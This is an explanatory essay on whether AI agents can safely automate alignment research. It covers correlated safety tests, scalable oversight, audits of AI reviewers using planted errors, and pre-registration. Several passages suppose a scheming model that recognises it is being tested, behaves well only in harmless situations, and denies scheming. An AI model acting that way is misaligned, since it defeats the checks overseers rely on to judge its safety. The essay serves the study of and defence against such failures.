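The other two reasons are conjectures. The first is that agents may make mistakes no person would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. This is plausible, but unfamiliar mistakes can also be easier to spot. For example, people needed no training to see that it was wrong to label a museum's new heating system a diversity project. Researchers could test the conjecture by putting real errors by agents and by people into the same papers and comparing how many of each kind reviewers find.

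Bowkis and colleagues also think that making a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) safe may require arguments that people can't follow. Such arguments might use concepts that people lack, or rules of thumb drawn from more data than anyone could read. Alignment research has no clear example of such an argument yet. The "inscrutable" drafts that Kirgis and colleagues complained about don't count, because their problem was bad writing.

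### What ten passed tests are worth

Bowkis and colleagues don't put numbers on the danger of combining evidence, but a simple invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose a safe model passes each of ten tests 90 percent of the time and an unsafe one passes each 30 percent of the time. The new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the evidence favours safety by

0.9¹⁰ / 0.3¹⁰ = 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000 to 1

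Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any model pass, perhaps because the model can tell that it is being tested. A safe model then passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.414, and an unsafe one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.100. The ratio is only about 4 to 1. If the researchers thought safe and unsafe equally likely before the tests, they should still put the chance that a model that passes all ten is unsafe at roughly one in five. If they assumed the tests were independent, they would put it at 1 in 59,000.

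More tests of the same kind don't help, and after a while they make things worse:

| Tests, all passed | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 6.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,000 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |

If the tests work, even a safe model passes all 20 only 12 percent of the time, so a perfect record starts to suggest that the tests are broken. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in archaeology, law and cryptography, and finds that even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach.

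Oddly, nine passes and one failure would be much better evidence of safety, at about 2,800 to 1, because the failure rules out a flaw that makes every test pass. (It doesn't rule out a flaw that affects only eight or nine of them.)

Using different kinds of test also helps. If the ten tests form two groups of five, each with an independent 10 percent chance of a flaw, ten passes favour safety by about 38 to 1. Lowering the chance of a single shared flaw from 10 to 1 percent gives similar odds, about 35 to 1. But it is hard to know the chance of a shared flaw, or to know that two groups of tests have nothing in common.

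### Generalisation and scalable oversight

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to reliably do tasks that people can't reliably grade. One possible remedy is generalisation, in which developers train agents on related tasks with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing an experiment that shows whether a model is honest.

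Their main doubt is that the training can't be better than the tests it is based on. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing very well. Developers also can't confirm that the skill has carried over if they can't judge the experiments the agent designs. They would need either a theory that predicts when skills transfer or a better way of judging the work.

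Scalable oversight is an attempt at the latter. It uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, often by splitting a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, two AI systems argue for and against a claim, and the human judge may only have to settle the one point that decides the dispute.

Splitting a question into smaller ones works best when the smaller ones have clear answers that combine by simple logic. In a safety assessment, one smaller question might be how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one, and experts may disagree about that too. Splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But the answers are probabilities with shared errors, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that combines them satisfactorily.

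They suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative experiments that people have time to check. The agent would be scored on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from the condensed version. People would have less to read, but a flaw shared by the original studies could easily survive, because the agent would score well for preserving their conclusions whether or not those conclusions were right.

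### The case for letting experiments check the rest

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered the same problem a year earlier, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), and was more hopeful. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they check whether a number has gone up. In what he calls normal science, such as biology, they test ideas with experiments, and in mathematics they can check proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker.

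Carlsmith thinks that a lot of alignment research is normal science, and unusually convenient science at that, since researchers can look inside a model and repeat an experiment in minutes. He expects agents to automate this part first. They could then do a huge amount of it to find out how well people can evaluate the rest. He suggests experiments such as these:

- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them.
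- Plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether help from AI lets them do better.
- Train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark, to learn how it will do on problems they can't.

Carlsmith also points out that people judge a piece of work partly by the process that produced it. For example, a detective may believe a detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems unable to invent one. Similarly, evidence that an agent is honestly trying to do good research would make its results more credible, even when nobody can fully check them.

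Jan Leike of Anthropic is also optimistic in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that researchers can already measure progress in many areas of alignment, for instance by having one model audit another. In his view, they also don't need to align a superintelligence themselves, only a model that they can trust and that is about as good as they are at alignment research. They will be able to read and understand that model's work. Arguments beyond human understanding would come up later, when better researchers than people are available to deal with them.

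Leike admits that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. As one substitute, he proposes having models replicate the most interesting results many times. That protects against chance, but copies of one model may repeat a shared flaw every time. A reader of the post added that all of the work involves judgement calls, including which results to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can separate out the fuzzy parts for special checking.

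Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that turning varied evidence into an accurate safety assessment is partly conceptual work, and that a flawed assessment may leave no chance to try again. Bowkis and colleagues also propose several experiments much like his, including tasks that only experts can mark. They disagree mainly about whether success on tasks with known answers is a good guide to success on the safety assessment, which has no known answer. The experiments seem worth doing on either view. The most relevant may be Bowkis and colleagues' proposal to test agents' forecasts of groups of related events, because it directly tests whether agents can combine correlated evidence.

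### Checks that don't need the right answer

Some checks from social science don't work in alignment research. A hand-coded sample can't settle whether the next model is scheming, because the coders don't know, and this also rules out statistical corrections that depend on such a sample. People can still hand-code smaller matters, such as whether a model stated a falsehood in each of 200 transcripts. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set of this kind to find the mistakes that AI judges share.

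Predictive validity is also hard to establish when the outcome might be a catastrophe. Researchers can test predictions about how the new model will behave in harmless situations, but a scheming model might behave well only in those situations. Respondent validation is even less useful, since an honest model and a scheming one would both deny scheming.

Planted errors are a better test because the researcher knows where they are. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and compared eleven AI review systems, some of them versions of the same model. The best system caught 71 errors and all eleven together caught 93, though Litvak didn't measure false alarms. If the systems had missed errors independently, fewer than one error in 6,000 would have escaped them all, but seven of the 100 did. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement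 about pre-registration. Subtler errors are harder for other systems to catch too. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest system caught 57 to 73 percent of the subtle errors planted in papers on astrophysics and machine learning.

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the planted errors and also find 14 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, about six of which remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If training has already removed the kinds of errors that reviewers notice, the real ones will be harder to find, and the estimate of six will be too low.

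Researchers can check the safety tests in a similar way by giving them to a model trained to misbehave. If the model passes all ten, the tests can't be relied on. If it fails several, they can at least detect misbehaviour in that model, though a more capable one might recognise them as tests. Leike reports early signs of this but thinks it played a minor role in the improvement of Anthropic's models.

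Reviewers can also still catch errors by checking how a study was done. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which audits for hidden methodological failures were right 53.7 percent of the time when they used only the finished paper, barely better than chance. With the records of the work, they were right 81.5 percent of the time. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that traces a reported number to the run that produced it. People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. Most of the numbers it couldn't certify were also fine, so a failure to certify is only a reason to look further. A correctly traced number may still come from a test that measures the wrong thing.

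Pre-registration doesn't require a known answer either. Before testing a model, researchers can record which results would stop its release, how they will combine the results, and how likely they think it is that all the tests share a flaw. If they write down 10 percent, they can't claim after the model gets ten perfect scores that their original estimate was 1 percent.
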